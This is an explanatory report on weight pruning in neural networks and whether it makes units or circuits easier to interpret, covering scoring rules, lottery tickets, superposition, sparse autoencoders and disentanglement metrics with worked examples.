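# Pruning and the interpretability of neural networks

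## Pruning and how networks represent features

Pruning a neural network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero or removing whole units. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and that determine what it computes. Engineers developed pruning to save storage, energy and time. Some researchers hope that a network with few parts left might also be easier to understand, because each part would then stand for one thing. But a network can shrink a great deal without that happening, and much of the difficulty in the subject is telling whether it has happened.

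### Weights, units and activations

A very small network is enough to show the parts. This one takes three numbers as input, feeds them to two hidden units and combines the results into one output:

- h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.05x₂ − 0.6x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.4x₃)
- y = 1.2h₁ − 0.7h₂

The eight multipliers are the weights. The units are h₁ and h₂, and a unit's value on a given input is its activation. The operation max(0, ·), called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Without a nonlinear operation such as this, the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. For the input (1, 2, 1), the activations are 0.4 and 1.9, and the output is −0.85.

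Real networks have far more units and usually add a constant, the bias, to each sum. In an image network, a unit is typically a convolutional filter, a small patch of weights that slides over the image, so its activation is a grid of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers like those above with attention layers, which move information between the words of a text.

Setting the two weights smallest in magnitude, 0.05 and −0.1, to zero leaves six of the eight, a sparsity of 25%. On the same input, the activations become 0.3 and 2.0 and the output becomes −1.04, a change of about 0.2. Further training of the six remaining weights can often reverse this change.

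### Scoring, zeroing and retraining

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, turned this into a procedure: train the network, zero every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold, retrain the rest, and repeat. They wanted to save energy. By their figures, fetching one number from off-chip memory used roughly 700 times as much energy as adding two numbers, so a mobile device would spend most of its power moving weights. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. They could remove about half of the connections without retraining before accuracy suffered, and about eight-ninths when they retrained and pruned in repeated rounds.

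If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, 80% of the original weights are left after one round, 64% after two (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% after three. After ten rounds about 11% are left, a sparsity level of 89%. Each round also removes fewer weights than the one before, from 20 of every 100 original weights in the first round to fewer than three in the tenth.

The effect of pruning depends on the score used to choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning, which Han and colleagues used, scores each weight by its absolute value. This works badly on very large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, only up to 10% sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

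A likely reason is that the inputs to a unit can differ greatly in scale. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually around 10, and a weight of 1 on an input that is usually around 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.5, which contributes about 5 to the sum, and keeps the 1, which contributes about 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that a few activations in these models are about 100 times larger than the rest. Their rule, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input (the square root of the summed squares) over a small sample of text. Wanda also compares weights only with others that feed the same unit, so every unit loses the same share of its connections. Comparing weights this way helped in language models, but Sun and colleagues saw no similar benefit in image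 classifiers.

SparseGPT scores a weight by the error that its removal would cause in the layer's output after other weights have shifted to compensate, and then carries out that shift. The score is w²/[H⁻¹], where H is a matrix that records how strongly the layer's inputs vary together and the bracket picks out the diagonal entry for the weight in question. If one ignores the correlations between inputs, the formula shrinks to the square of Wanda's score, so the two rules are close relatives. Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of the LLaMA language models by each rule, without retraining, and averaged accuracy over seven tasks:

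| Rule | What it scores | Surviving weights | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | – | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Magnitude | size of the weight | unchanged | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| SparseGPT | error after compensation | adjusted | 54.9% | 66.3% |
| Wanda | size of the weight × norm of its input | unchanged | 54.2% | 66.7% |

The larger model loses almost nothing under the two newer rules, while the smaller one loses five to six points. Later work refines the score. For example, *Wanda++* (2025) adds information from gradients, which measure how the model's error changes as a weight changes.

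### Single weights or whole units

All of these results concern unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. The units stay but have fewer connections, although a unit that loses all its inputs or all its outputs drops out of the computation. Structured pruning deletes whole units, filters or attention heads. In the small network above, it might remove h₂ along with its three incoming weights and one outgoing weight.

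Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, explain that engineers often prefer structured pruning because it leaves a smaller but still dense network, which runs faster on ordinary hardware. Unstructured pruning leaves scattered zeros, which may bring no speed-up until a large share of the weights has gone. But structured pruning reduces accuracy more. Frantar and Alistarh note that good methods easily reach 90% unstructured sparsity on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, while removing more than half of the network in whole columns without losing accuracy is hard even with extensive retraining. Practitioners therefore often add a recovery step. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, combines structured pruning with distillation, in which a small network trains to imitate a larger one, to produce a Polish-language model.

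Structured pruning leaves fewer units to interpret, while unstructured pruning leaves fewer connections to trace when explaining any one unit.

### Four routes to a sparse network

Two networks with the same share of zeros can have very different histories, and the history affects what one may conclude from them.

One-shot pruning without retraining takes the least compute. Wanda and SparseGPT both work this way, and can make a dense model sparse within hours, even at the largest scale Frantar and Alistarh tried. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so if a unit responds to different inputs after pruning, the cause must be missing connections, either its own or those of units upstream.

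Fine-tuning after pruning trains the network further, usually at the low learning rate (the size of each training step) used at the end of the original training. This changes the surviving weights, so a unit may change what it responds to for reasons that have little to do with the weights set to zero. Comparing the result with the original network therefore mixes the effect of pruning with that of extra training, unless the researcher also gives the original network the same extra training.

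Lottery-ticket rewinding began as an attempt to explain why small networks produced by pruning trained poorly from scratch, even though a trained network could work with a tenth of its weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the cause was the networks' starting weights. They hypothesised that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the test accuracy of the whole network in at most the same number of training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they trained a network, pruned the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and repeated the cycle.

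Frankle and Carbin pruned a classifier of handwritten digits with 266,000 weights, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round, or 10% in the output layer. After three rounds, with 51.3% of the weights left, the subnetwork learned faster than the full network and reached higher accuracy. It learned fastest with 21.1% left, reaching its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Its performance did not fall back to the full network's level until 3.6% of the weights were left. As a control, they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. With 21% of the weights left, the reinitialised networks took about 2.5 times as long to reach their best validation loss and ended half a percentage point less accurate, so the pattern of connections alone did not explain the success.

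The claim weakened at larger scale. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested the procedure on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The subnetwork fell 2.4 points short of the full network and barely beat one with randomly chosen connections. It caught up when the remaining connections were reset to their values from the fifth pass through the data instead of their initial values. "Rewinding" usually means this later reset.

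In the experiments in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021), winning tickets seemed to retrain towards the same regions of weight space that the dense network had reached in training. This suggests that the choice of surviving connections carries over information from the dense network. If so, for interpretability research, a winning ticket is a poor substitute for a network that was sparse from the start.

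Rewinding is useful even without the hypothesis. Renda and colleagues tested it as a way to retrain pruned networks and found that it gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning. A variant that rewinds only the learning-rate schedule and leaves the weights at their trained values did as well or better. Using this variant, they cut ResNet-50 to about a sixth of its size with no loss of accuracy.

In weight-sparse training, by contrast, most weights are zero for much of the training run. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) start with a dense network and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduce the number of weights they keep over roughly the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A weight set to zero at one step can become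 nonzero again later, so this is not pruning in the strict sense. The difference from pruning after training matters because the network has to develop its internal representations under the sparsity constraint.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

To interpret a network, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network's activations represent, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a sentence. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with two units, for example, each pair of activations is a point in a plane, and a feature is a direction in that plane. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. When several features are present, these movements add up.

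The definition of a feature is less settled than this geometry suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider "any function of the input" too broad, because an arbitrary mixture of cat and car would qualify. They consider "whatever humans find understandable" too narrow, because a network might use a property that nobody has yet understood. They prefer "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit", though they concede that this is slightly circular. A study that matches units against a list of human concepts can find only features that humans understand.

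Features often do not lie along the axis of a single unit, which makes a network harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit in an image network that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such units are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

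One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

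In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows stand 72° apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along the next arrow gives cos 72°, about 0.31, although the feature there is absent. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes this false reading. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present together, the readout is 0.62, and subtracting 0.31 still leaves a false reading of 0.31. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur together. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that represented features can all be at right angles only while they do not outnumber the dimensions, so beyond that point some overlap is unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these toy results carry over to real networks.

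A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition after the fact. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction, each f says how strongly that direction is active on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a layer of 512 units and studied in detail one dictionary with 4,096 features, many of which were much easier to describe than the units. They left open whether a network is composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description. Unlike pruning, an SAE leaves the network's weights unchanged and only gives people different terms for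 describing the network.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations

In the pentagon experiment, "sparse" meant that each feature was rare in the data. Sparse weights mean that a network has few connections, and sparse activations mean that few units are active on any given input. These meanings are easy to confuse, which can make an argument invalid. The number of weights coming into a unit doesn't determine how often it is active, since a unit with a single incoming weight may be active on every input and one with thousands may be active on almost none.

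Weight sparsity and activation sparsity can differ widely. Han and colleagues report that in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, 9% of the weights survived pruning, while 36% of the activations were nonzero on average. For the corresponding layer of VGG-16, a larger image classifier, the figures were 4% and 38%. Gao and colleagues impose the two kinds of sparsity separately, allowing one in four activations but only one in a thousand weights to be nonzero in the same models. But they also report that as weights became sparser, a few large values came to dominate the activations, even without direct pressure on the activations to be sparse.

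Sparse activations do not guarantee monosemantic units either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic units. Their explanation uses a single on-off unit and four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the unit fires only for A, the model predicts A's word correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic unit. The idea that sparse weights keep features apart better is a separate hypothesis.

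### Pruning a model and pruning to find a circuit

Researchers also use pruning to analyze networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections proposed to carry out one task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. To find one, Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to each small part of a trained model and train only the switches, to keep error on the task low with as few parts on as possible. Switching a part off fixes it at its average activation rather than at zero. This is a form of ablation, which means disabling a part to see what it does.

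The result is a claim about the full model, which still exists. It can be unfaithful, meaning that the selected parts may do the task in isolation although the intact model does it differently. This problem does not arise when the pruned network is itself the model in use, because the network is not a claim about another model. Gao and colleagues do both in one paper by training a weight-sparse model and then pruning it again for each task to find circuits inside it.

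### The efficiency effect and the interpretability effect

Renda and colleagues define the efficiency of a pruned network by the resources needed to store or run it. Pruning can also leave researchers with fewer parts to inspect, so this report uses "efficiency effect" for any saving in storage, computation or parts to inspect that does not change what each remaining part represents. An "interpretability effect" is a change in what the remaining parts represent that makes them easier to understand. Papers often call such a change "disentangling", a word with several senses.

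A unit with 1,000 incoming weights might respond to both cat faces and car fronts. If pruning removes 900 of those weights and the unit still responds to both, a researcher has only a tenth as many connections to trace, which helps, but the unit is as polysemantic as before. If it now responds only to cat faces, its representation has changed, and the researcher would next want to check whether another unit now responds to car fronts or the network has become worse at recognising cars.

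After pruning a digit classifier, Han and colleagues plotted the surviving weights of its first layer. These were concentrated at the centre of the image, where the digits are, and most of the connections to the edges were gone. But magnitude pruning removes weights that training has already made small, so the dense network probably had the same pattern, only harder to see. The plot also doesn't show what any hidden unit responds to, so on this evidence the clearer pattern is an efficiency effect.

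## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

Researchers use "disentangled" for at least five properties of a network, and a network can have one of them without the others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition is widely accepted. A claim that pruning disentangles a network therefore means little unless the reader knows which property the author means.

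| Sense | What it describes | What would count as an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Factor disentanglement | single units | each unit carries fewer of the factors that generated the data |
| Concept matching | single units | more units respond to one human concept each |
| Dictionary disentanglement | directions that an SAE finds | a dictionary of the same size reconstructs the activations equally well, with features that are easier to understand |
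| Task separation | circuits | circuits have fewer parts and share fewer of them, at equal faithfulness |
| Modularity | the pattern of weights | less connection strength runs between groups of units than in a random network with as many weights |

Factor disentanglement and concept matching are easy to confuse. A factor of variation is one of the quantities that produced the data, such as the size or position of a shape in a drawing, and a complete list of factors determines the whole image. A concept is anything people have a word for, such as "dog" or "striped", so no list of concepts is complete. Network dissection tests concept matching by comparing a unit's activations with labelled images. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI* that such tests depend on the variety of the images and the quality of the labels.

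Dictionary disentanglement doesn't require any single unit to be understandable. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), for example, uses the word for benchmark scores that measure how cleanly changing SAE features alters one attribute without affecting the others. Gao and colleagues call circuits disentangled when they are compact. Modularity is the only one of the five that a researcher can compute from the weights alone.

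### Scoring units against known factors

To measure factor disentanglement, researchers must know the true factors behind their data, so they usually use images they have rendered themselves. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot from five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. They trained several models to represent each picture as a code of ten numbers, treated here as units. For each factor, they trained a regressor, a separate model that predicts the factor from the code, and recorded how much each unit contributed to the prediction.

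Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. Dividing each importance by the unit's total over all K factors gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The unit's score is one minus the entropy of its shares, with logarithms to base K:

Dᵢ = 1 − H_K(Pᵢ), where H_K(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and taking the logarithm in base K makes its maximum 1. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that matters equally for all factors to 1 for a unit that matters for only one factor.

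With two factors, shape and position, a unit with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47, so its score is about 0.53. A unit with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1 and scores 0. The score falls steeply near the top, since a 10% share for a second factor lowers it from 1 to about 0.53. The score also depends on the number of factors. If the data had three more factors that the evenly split unit did not carry, its score would rise from 0 to 1 − log₅ 2, or about 0.57, without any change in the unit.

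The overall score is an average of the units' scores, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance, so dead units have almost no effect on it. Eastwood and Williams also report completeness and informativeness. Completeness applies the same formula across the units for each factor, and is high when one unit carries all the information about that factor. If two units both carry shape and nothing else, each is perfectly disentangled, but the completeness score for shape is 0. Informativeness is the regressor's prediction error. Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are together known as DCI.

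The choice of regressor strongly affects the disentanglement score. Principal component analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29 with a linear regressor and 0.50 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A β-VAE, one of the neural models in the comparison, scored 0.66 with the linear regressor and 0.90 with the random forest. A difference of that size between a dense and a pruned network would not show that pruning had changed disentanglement if the two scores came from different regressors.

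Removing whole units can also raise the average score misleadingly. Suppose a code consists of the two units above, weighted equally, so that its overall score is about 0.27. If pruning deletes the evenly split unit and leaves the importances of the other unchanged, the score doubles to 0.53, even though the surviving unit represents exactly what it did before. Only a unit-by-unit comparison, together with the prediction error, would show that the code had lost information and that no unit had become more disentangled.

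Many papers use the mutual information gap, or MIG, instead. For each factor, MIG takes the two units that carry the most information about it and computes the difference between those two amounts, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A weakness of MIG, noted in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020), is that it allows a single unit to carry several factors. For example, a set of drawings might show a circle or a square, on the left or on the right. If one unit takes a different value for each of the four combinations and a second unit carries no information, MIG is 1 for both factors, while the DCI disentanglement score is 0. DCI is therefore the better measure of whether pruning makes units monosemantic, even though Locatello and colleagues found the two scores strongly correlated on one of their datasets.

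### Why data alone cannot identify the factors

The factor scores need labels, but most methods for finding factors don't use them. Locatello and colleagues proved that no such method can succeed in general. They assumed that the true factors are independent and showed that there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors with the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on every original one.

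The simplest case has two independent factors, a and b, that both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two new quantities:

- u = (a + b)/√2
- v = (a − b)/√2

This rotates the cloud of points (a, b) by 45° (with a reflection), and because the cloud is round, it looks the same afterwards. So u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that generates images from a and b can generate the same images, equally often, from u and v by first converting them back to a and b. A method given only the images therefore cannot determine which pair is the true one. If it returns a and b, its representation is correct if those are the true factors, but completely entangled if u and v are. Locatello and colleagues stress that the result also covers distributions that are not round, such as uniform ones, where the scrambling is more complicated than a rotation.

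They conclude that success requires two kinds of assumptions. The first is built into the model and narrows the solutions that training can reach. The second is about the data, and it must hold for those solutions to match the process that produced the images.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. The random seed and a method's settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. A researcher who compares one dense model with one pruned model could therefore easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of pruning.

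### Sparsity as the missing assumption

A small example suggests that some kind of sparsity, though not necessarily sparsity in the weights, can supply what the theorem requires. One lamp, with brightness a, lights the left half of a picture, and another, with brightness b, lights the right half. If the picture is described by a and b, each half depends on one factor, which makes two connections. If it is described by u and v, which are mixtures of a and b, each half depends on both factors, which makes four. A training method that penalises connections would therefore favour a and b.

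Suppose instead that the real factors are u and v, the overall brightness and the contrast between the halves. The method still picks a and b because that description is sparser, so it gets the factors wrong. The penalty applies only to the model, so the method can find the real factors only if the true process is also sparse.

Several theorems make this precise. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that the sources are recoverable if the true mixing has a suitable sparse pattern and the estimation also favours sparsity. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends this to data with more observed variables than sources, and shows that when some sources break the assumptions, the others can still be recoverable.

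Other work uses different forms of sparsity. In *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2022), each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions. *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (2024) relies on sparse changes in how factors affect a target variable.

None of this transfers directly to a pruned network, because the theorems concern which quantities depend on which, and sparse weights do not guarantee sparse dependence. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization* (2021) notes that multiplying sparse matrices need not give a sparse matrix. If every unit takes input from only two units in the layer below, a unit ten layers up can still depend on 2¹⁰, or 1,024, inputs. Nonlinear operations can also make the dependence sparse in a network with dense weights.

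The direction also differs, since the sparse map in the ICA results runs from factors to data, while a classifier's weights run from data to a label. The ICA results also require a preference for sparsity while the representation is forming. Post-hoc pruning happens after dense training has already formed a representation, so weight-sparse training is the better candidate for disentanglement. Even then, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that undoing superposition may require assumptions besides weight sparsity. Weight sparsity is a plausible assumption about the model, but there is no proof that it picks out the right factors.

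### How the senses come apart

A network can perform its tasks with small, separate circuits and still consist of polysemantic units. Suppose one unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, and the network uses it only to tell cats from dogs. Another unit responds to lorries and dog ears, and the network uses it only to tell lorries from cars. Pictures for one task never contain objects from the other. Each circuit then consists of a single polysemantic unit, and the two circuits share no units.

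In real models, disentanglement is only partial. Gao and colleagues checked the parts of a circuit for closing quotation marks against the model's full training data and found that some but not all of them kept a single meaning across that data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several parts that also had other functions.

Concept matching can also fail by counting units that the network does not use. A unit might be active exactly when a picture contains a tree but have outgoing weights that are all zero. It would pass any test that compares activations with labels, yet removing it would change no output. Räuker and colleagues call units that a network does not need "frivolous" and list them as a hazard for interpretation. The DCI score has the same problem, because it relies on a separate regressor and does not measure whether the network itself uses the information.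 Pruning the tree unit would lower the number of concept-matching units without changing the network's behaviour or anything worth explaining about it.

A network can be modular without separating its tasks or having monosemantic units. If two copies of a dense network are connected only by averaging their outputs, the combined network divides almost perfectly into two groups, but every task runs through both groups and every unit is as polysemantic as it was in the original. A representation can also be disentangled in the dictionary sense but not in the unit-based senses. Elhage and colleagues describe a pentagon in which five features share two dimensions. A dictionary with five directions can describe all five features, even though there are too few units for each feature to have its own.

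These cases are artificial, but the senses of disentanglement also diverge in a trained network. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70% of the weights of a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kinds of layers as most language models, and retrained it. The weights became markedly more modular, but the circuits behind the model's decisions about single classes became slightly larger. Across 100 classes, changes in circuit size had no clear relation to changes in how selectively units or SAE features responded, so evidence for disentanglement in one sense is poor evidence for it in another.

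### Factor-based scores on pruned networks

A literature search turned up no study that computes DCI or MIG on a network before and after pruning its weights, though four studies come close. The experiment looks easy to run, since the datasets and the code for the scores are public and the models are small.

*Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models* (2020) pruned β-VAEs, which constrain the code more strongly than standard VAEs to encourage disentanglement. It reports winning tickets at 87% sparsity, judged by the quality of the generated images and classification accuracy. Neither measure shows whether the code still separated the factors.

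Shneider, Rostami and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Disentanglement on Pruning Neural Networks*, asked the reverse question, whether disentangling a network makes it easier to prune. They attached classifiers to β-VAEs and removed half of the weights by magnitude. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, accuracy at one setting of β rose from 47% before pruning to 51% after it, but the standard deviations were 9 and 10 points. At the strongest setting, accuracy was at chance with or without pruning. They called their results inconclusive. They assumed that a larger β would produce disentanglement and did not measure it. For future work, they proposed measuring it with MIG on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes drawn from known factors.

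Removing weights from language models has separated factors, but only when labelled examples guided which weights to remove. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) kept the weights of the language model BERT fixed and trained on-off masks over them, one for each property. For film reviews, one mask was meant to keep sentiment and the other genre. With the sentiment mask, the model classified sentiment correctly 88.0% of the time, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the representation) recovered the genre 72.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model classified sentiment correctly 87.5% of the time, but the probe recovered the genre 85.5% of the time.

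Zhang and colleagues then combined the masks with magnitude pruning of up to 95% of the weights and could still separate meaning from syntax. This shows that a sparse subnetwork can keep one property and lose much of another when that separation is the training objective. Magnitude pruning alone has no such objective. The study's probes read whole vectors, so the result does not show what individual units encode.

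*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) is the only study here that tracks a factor-based score as sparsity increases. The study combined a VAE with sparse autoencoders and, over 50 passes through the data, cut the number of dictionary units that could be active at once from 500 to 50. This made the activations sparse, not the weights. On dSprites, MIG stayed roughly stable and ended at 0.14. On Shapes3D, a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes, it drifted down to 0.18. Meanwhile, the share of dictionary units that were almost never active rose from 1% to 34% on dSprites and from 5% to 63% on Shapes3D.

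Stable disentanglement need not conflict with collapsing units, though Roy and colleagues see a paradox in the combination. They measured MIG on the VAE's code of ten numbers, whereas the dying units belonged to a separate dictionary of 8,192. The code's MIG was also only 0.14, so it was poorly disentangled to begin with and its score had little room to fall.

The paper's count of specialised units, those that share a lot of information with at least one factor, fell from 905 to 328 on Shapes3D. For dSprites the paper gives two different final counts, 1,188 and 328. The larger one equals the count it reports before sparsification, so the size of any fall is unclear. The count can also include units that carry several factors, such as both shape and position, which the DCI score penalises.

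## Three hypotheses about pruning and the arguments for each

The hope that pruning would make neural networks easier to understand is decades old. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) traces it to work by Hassibi and Stork in 1992 and describes progress since then as limited. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, made it testable by setting it beside two rivals:

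- No effect: pruning leaves interpretability much as it was until it has removed so many weights that accuracy falls.
- Improvement: unneeded weights obscure a simpler function that the network has learned, so removing them makes the network easier to understand.
- Harm: a large network has room to represent many concepts recognisably, and a network with fewer weights must compress them into forms that are harder to recognise.

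Their own experiment, on one image classifier, favoured the hypothesis that pruning has no effect. It tested only one pruning method and measured only concept matching, not the other senses of disentanglement. Judging whether the result would hold in other cases requires knowing why each hypothesis might be true.

The hypotheses differ mainly in what they predict will happen before pruning starts to reduce accuracy. Once pruning has damaged the network, a loss of recognisable concepts is consistent both with pruning having no effect on interpretability and with pruning harming it.

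### The argument for no effect

Frankle and Bau concluded that weights which are superfluous for accuracy are superfluous for interpretability too. One argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Pruning removes weights that barely affect the network's output.
2. Weights that barely affect the output barely affect what each unit responds to.
3. Retraining repairs the existing representation and does not build a new one.

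The claim about the output is roughly true at moderate sparsity if the pruning rule suits the network, but false for magnitude pruning of very large language models.

The inference from a nearly unchanged output to nearly unchanged units is weaker. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of many features at once. Many units had one large weight on a "primary" feature and smaller weights on "secondary" ones. Suppose that a unit has a weight of 1 on dog ears and 0.2 on tree bark. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight first. If other units also represent tree bark, the output barely changes, but a polysemantic unit has become monosemantic. A test based only on the unit's strongest activations would miss this change, because dog ears caused those activations before pruning too.

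A small weight can also be essential. In the same networks, Elhage and colleagues found units that stored one feature with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of ½, and another with an incoming weight of −½ and an outgoing weight of 2. Each feature passes through at full size, since 2 × ½ and ½ × 2 are both 1. Another unit suppresses the resulting interference. Magnitude pruning would delete both weights of size ½. The unit would then respond only to the first feature and send its signal only to the output for the second. It would score better on a test of what activates it, even though it would now do the wrong thing.

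Whether retraining builds a new representation depends on the method. Frankle and Bau used rewinding because it lets a network retrain from near the start, while fine-tuning at a low learning rate severely limits what the network can relearn. But Maene and colleagues found that winning tickets seem to return to the region of weight space that the dense network reached, so the extra freedom from rewinding may matter less than it appears to.

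### The argument for improvement

Frankle and Bau's reasoning for improvement also comes apart into three premises:

1. A trained dense network contains a simpler network that does the same work, along with weights that do nothing useful.
2. Pruning removes the useless weights and leaves the simpler network.
3. The simpler network is easier to understand.

Winning tickets show that dense networks often contain subnetworks with far fewer weights and equal accuracy. But a network with few weights does not necessarily have simple units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may noisily imitate much larger sparse networks in which every feature has its own unit. If so, the network that would be easy to read has more units than the real one, so pruning cannot produce it.

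Whether deletion helps therefore depends on why the units are polysemantic. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes two causes. There may be too many features for the available units, or the features' directions may be rotated relative to the units. Pruning can undo a rotation, for example in a network with two features and two hidden units.

The two features, x₁ and x₂, pass through the hidden units, and the transposed weights read them out again. This means that the weight from a feature to a unit also serves as the weight from that unit back to the feature. There is no ReLU. With a rotation of 30°, the network is:

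- h₁ = 0.866x₁ − 0.5x₂
- h₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂
- x₁′ = 0.866h₁ + 0.5h₂
- x₂′ = −0.5h₁ + 0.866h₂

If only x₁ is present, at strength 1, the activations are 0.866 and 0.5. The readout is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for the first feature and −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 for the second. The reconstruction is perfect, although both units respond to both features. Any other angle would work as well. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating all the weights of such a model gives another model with identical behaviour, so nothing in ordinary training makes the features line up with the units.

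Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity deletes the two weights of size 0.5 from both the input side and the readout, so each unit now carries one feature. The outputs fall to 0.866², or 75%, of their correct values, and retraining restores them by raising the two remaining weights to 1. The same extra training would have left the dense network unchanged, because its error was already zero. The change in the units is therefore due to pruning and counts as an interpretability effect.

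At 45°, all four weights have the same size, 0.707, so their magnitudes give no guidance. There are six ways to delete two of the four:

| Deleted weights | Number of ways | Result before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| one from each unit and one from each feature | 2 | each unit carries one feature, at 50% strength |
| both weights of one unit | 2 | both features share the other unit |
| both weights of one feature | 2 | that feature disappears, and the other stays spread over both units |

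Retraining restores a feature that is at half strength, but it cannot restore a feature with no weights left, or give two features separate units when only one unit is connected. Suppose h₁ survives, with weights of 0.707 and −0.707. If the outputs have a ReLU, retraining can change these weights to 1 and −1. The network then recovers either feature when it occurs alone but fails when both are present. This is the simplest kind of superposition. Comparing weights only within each unit, as Wanda does, would prevent a unit from losing both its weights, but could still delete a feature.

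The example favours pruning in one respect, because its hidden units have no ReLU. With a ReLU on each unit, rotating the features changes what the network computes, and Elhage and colleagues found that features often line up with units even without pruning. Features are more likely to be rotated where no such operation singles out the units, as in a transformer's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

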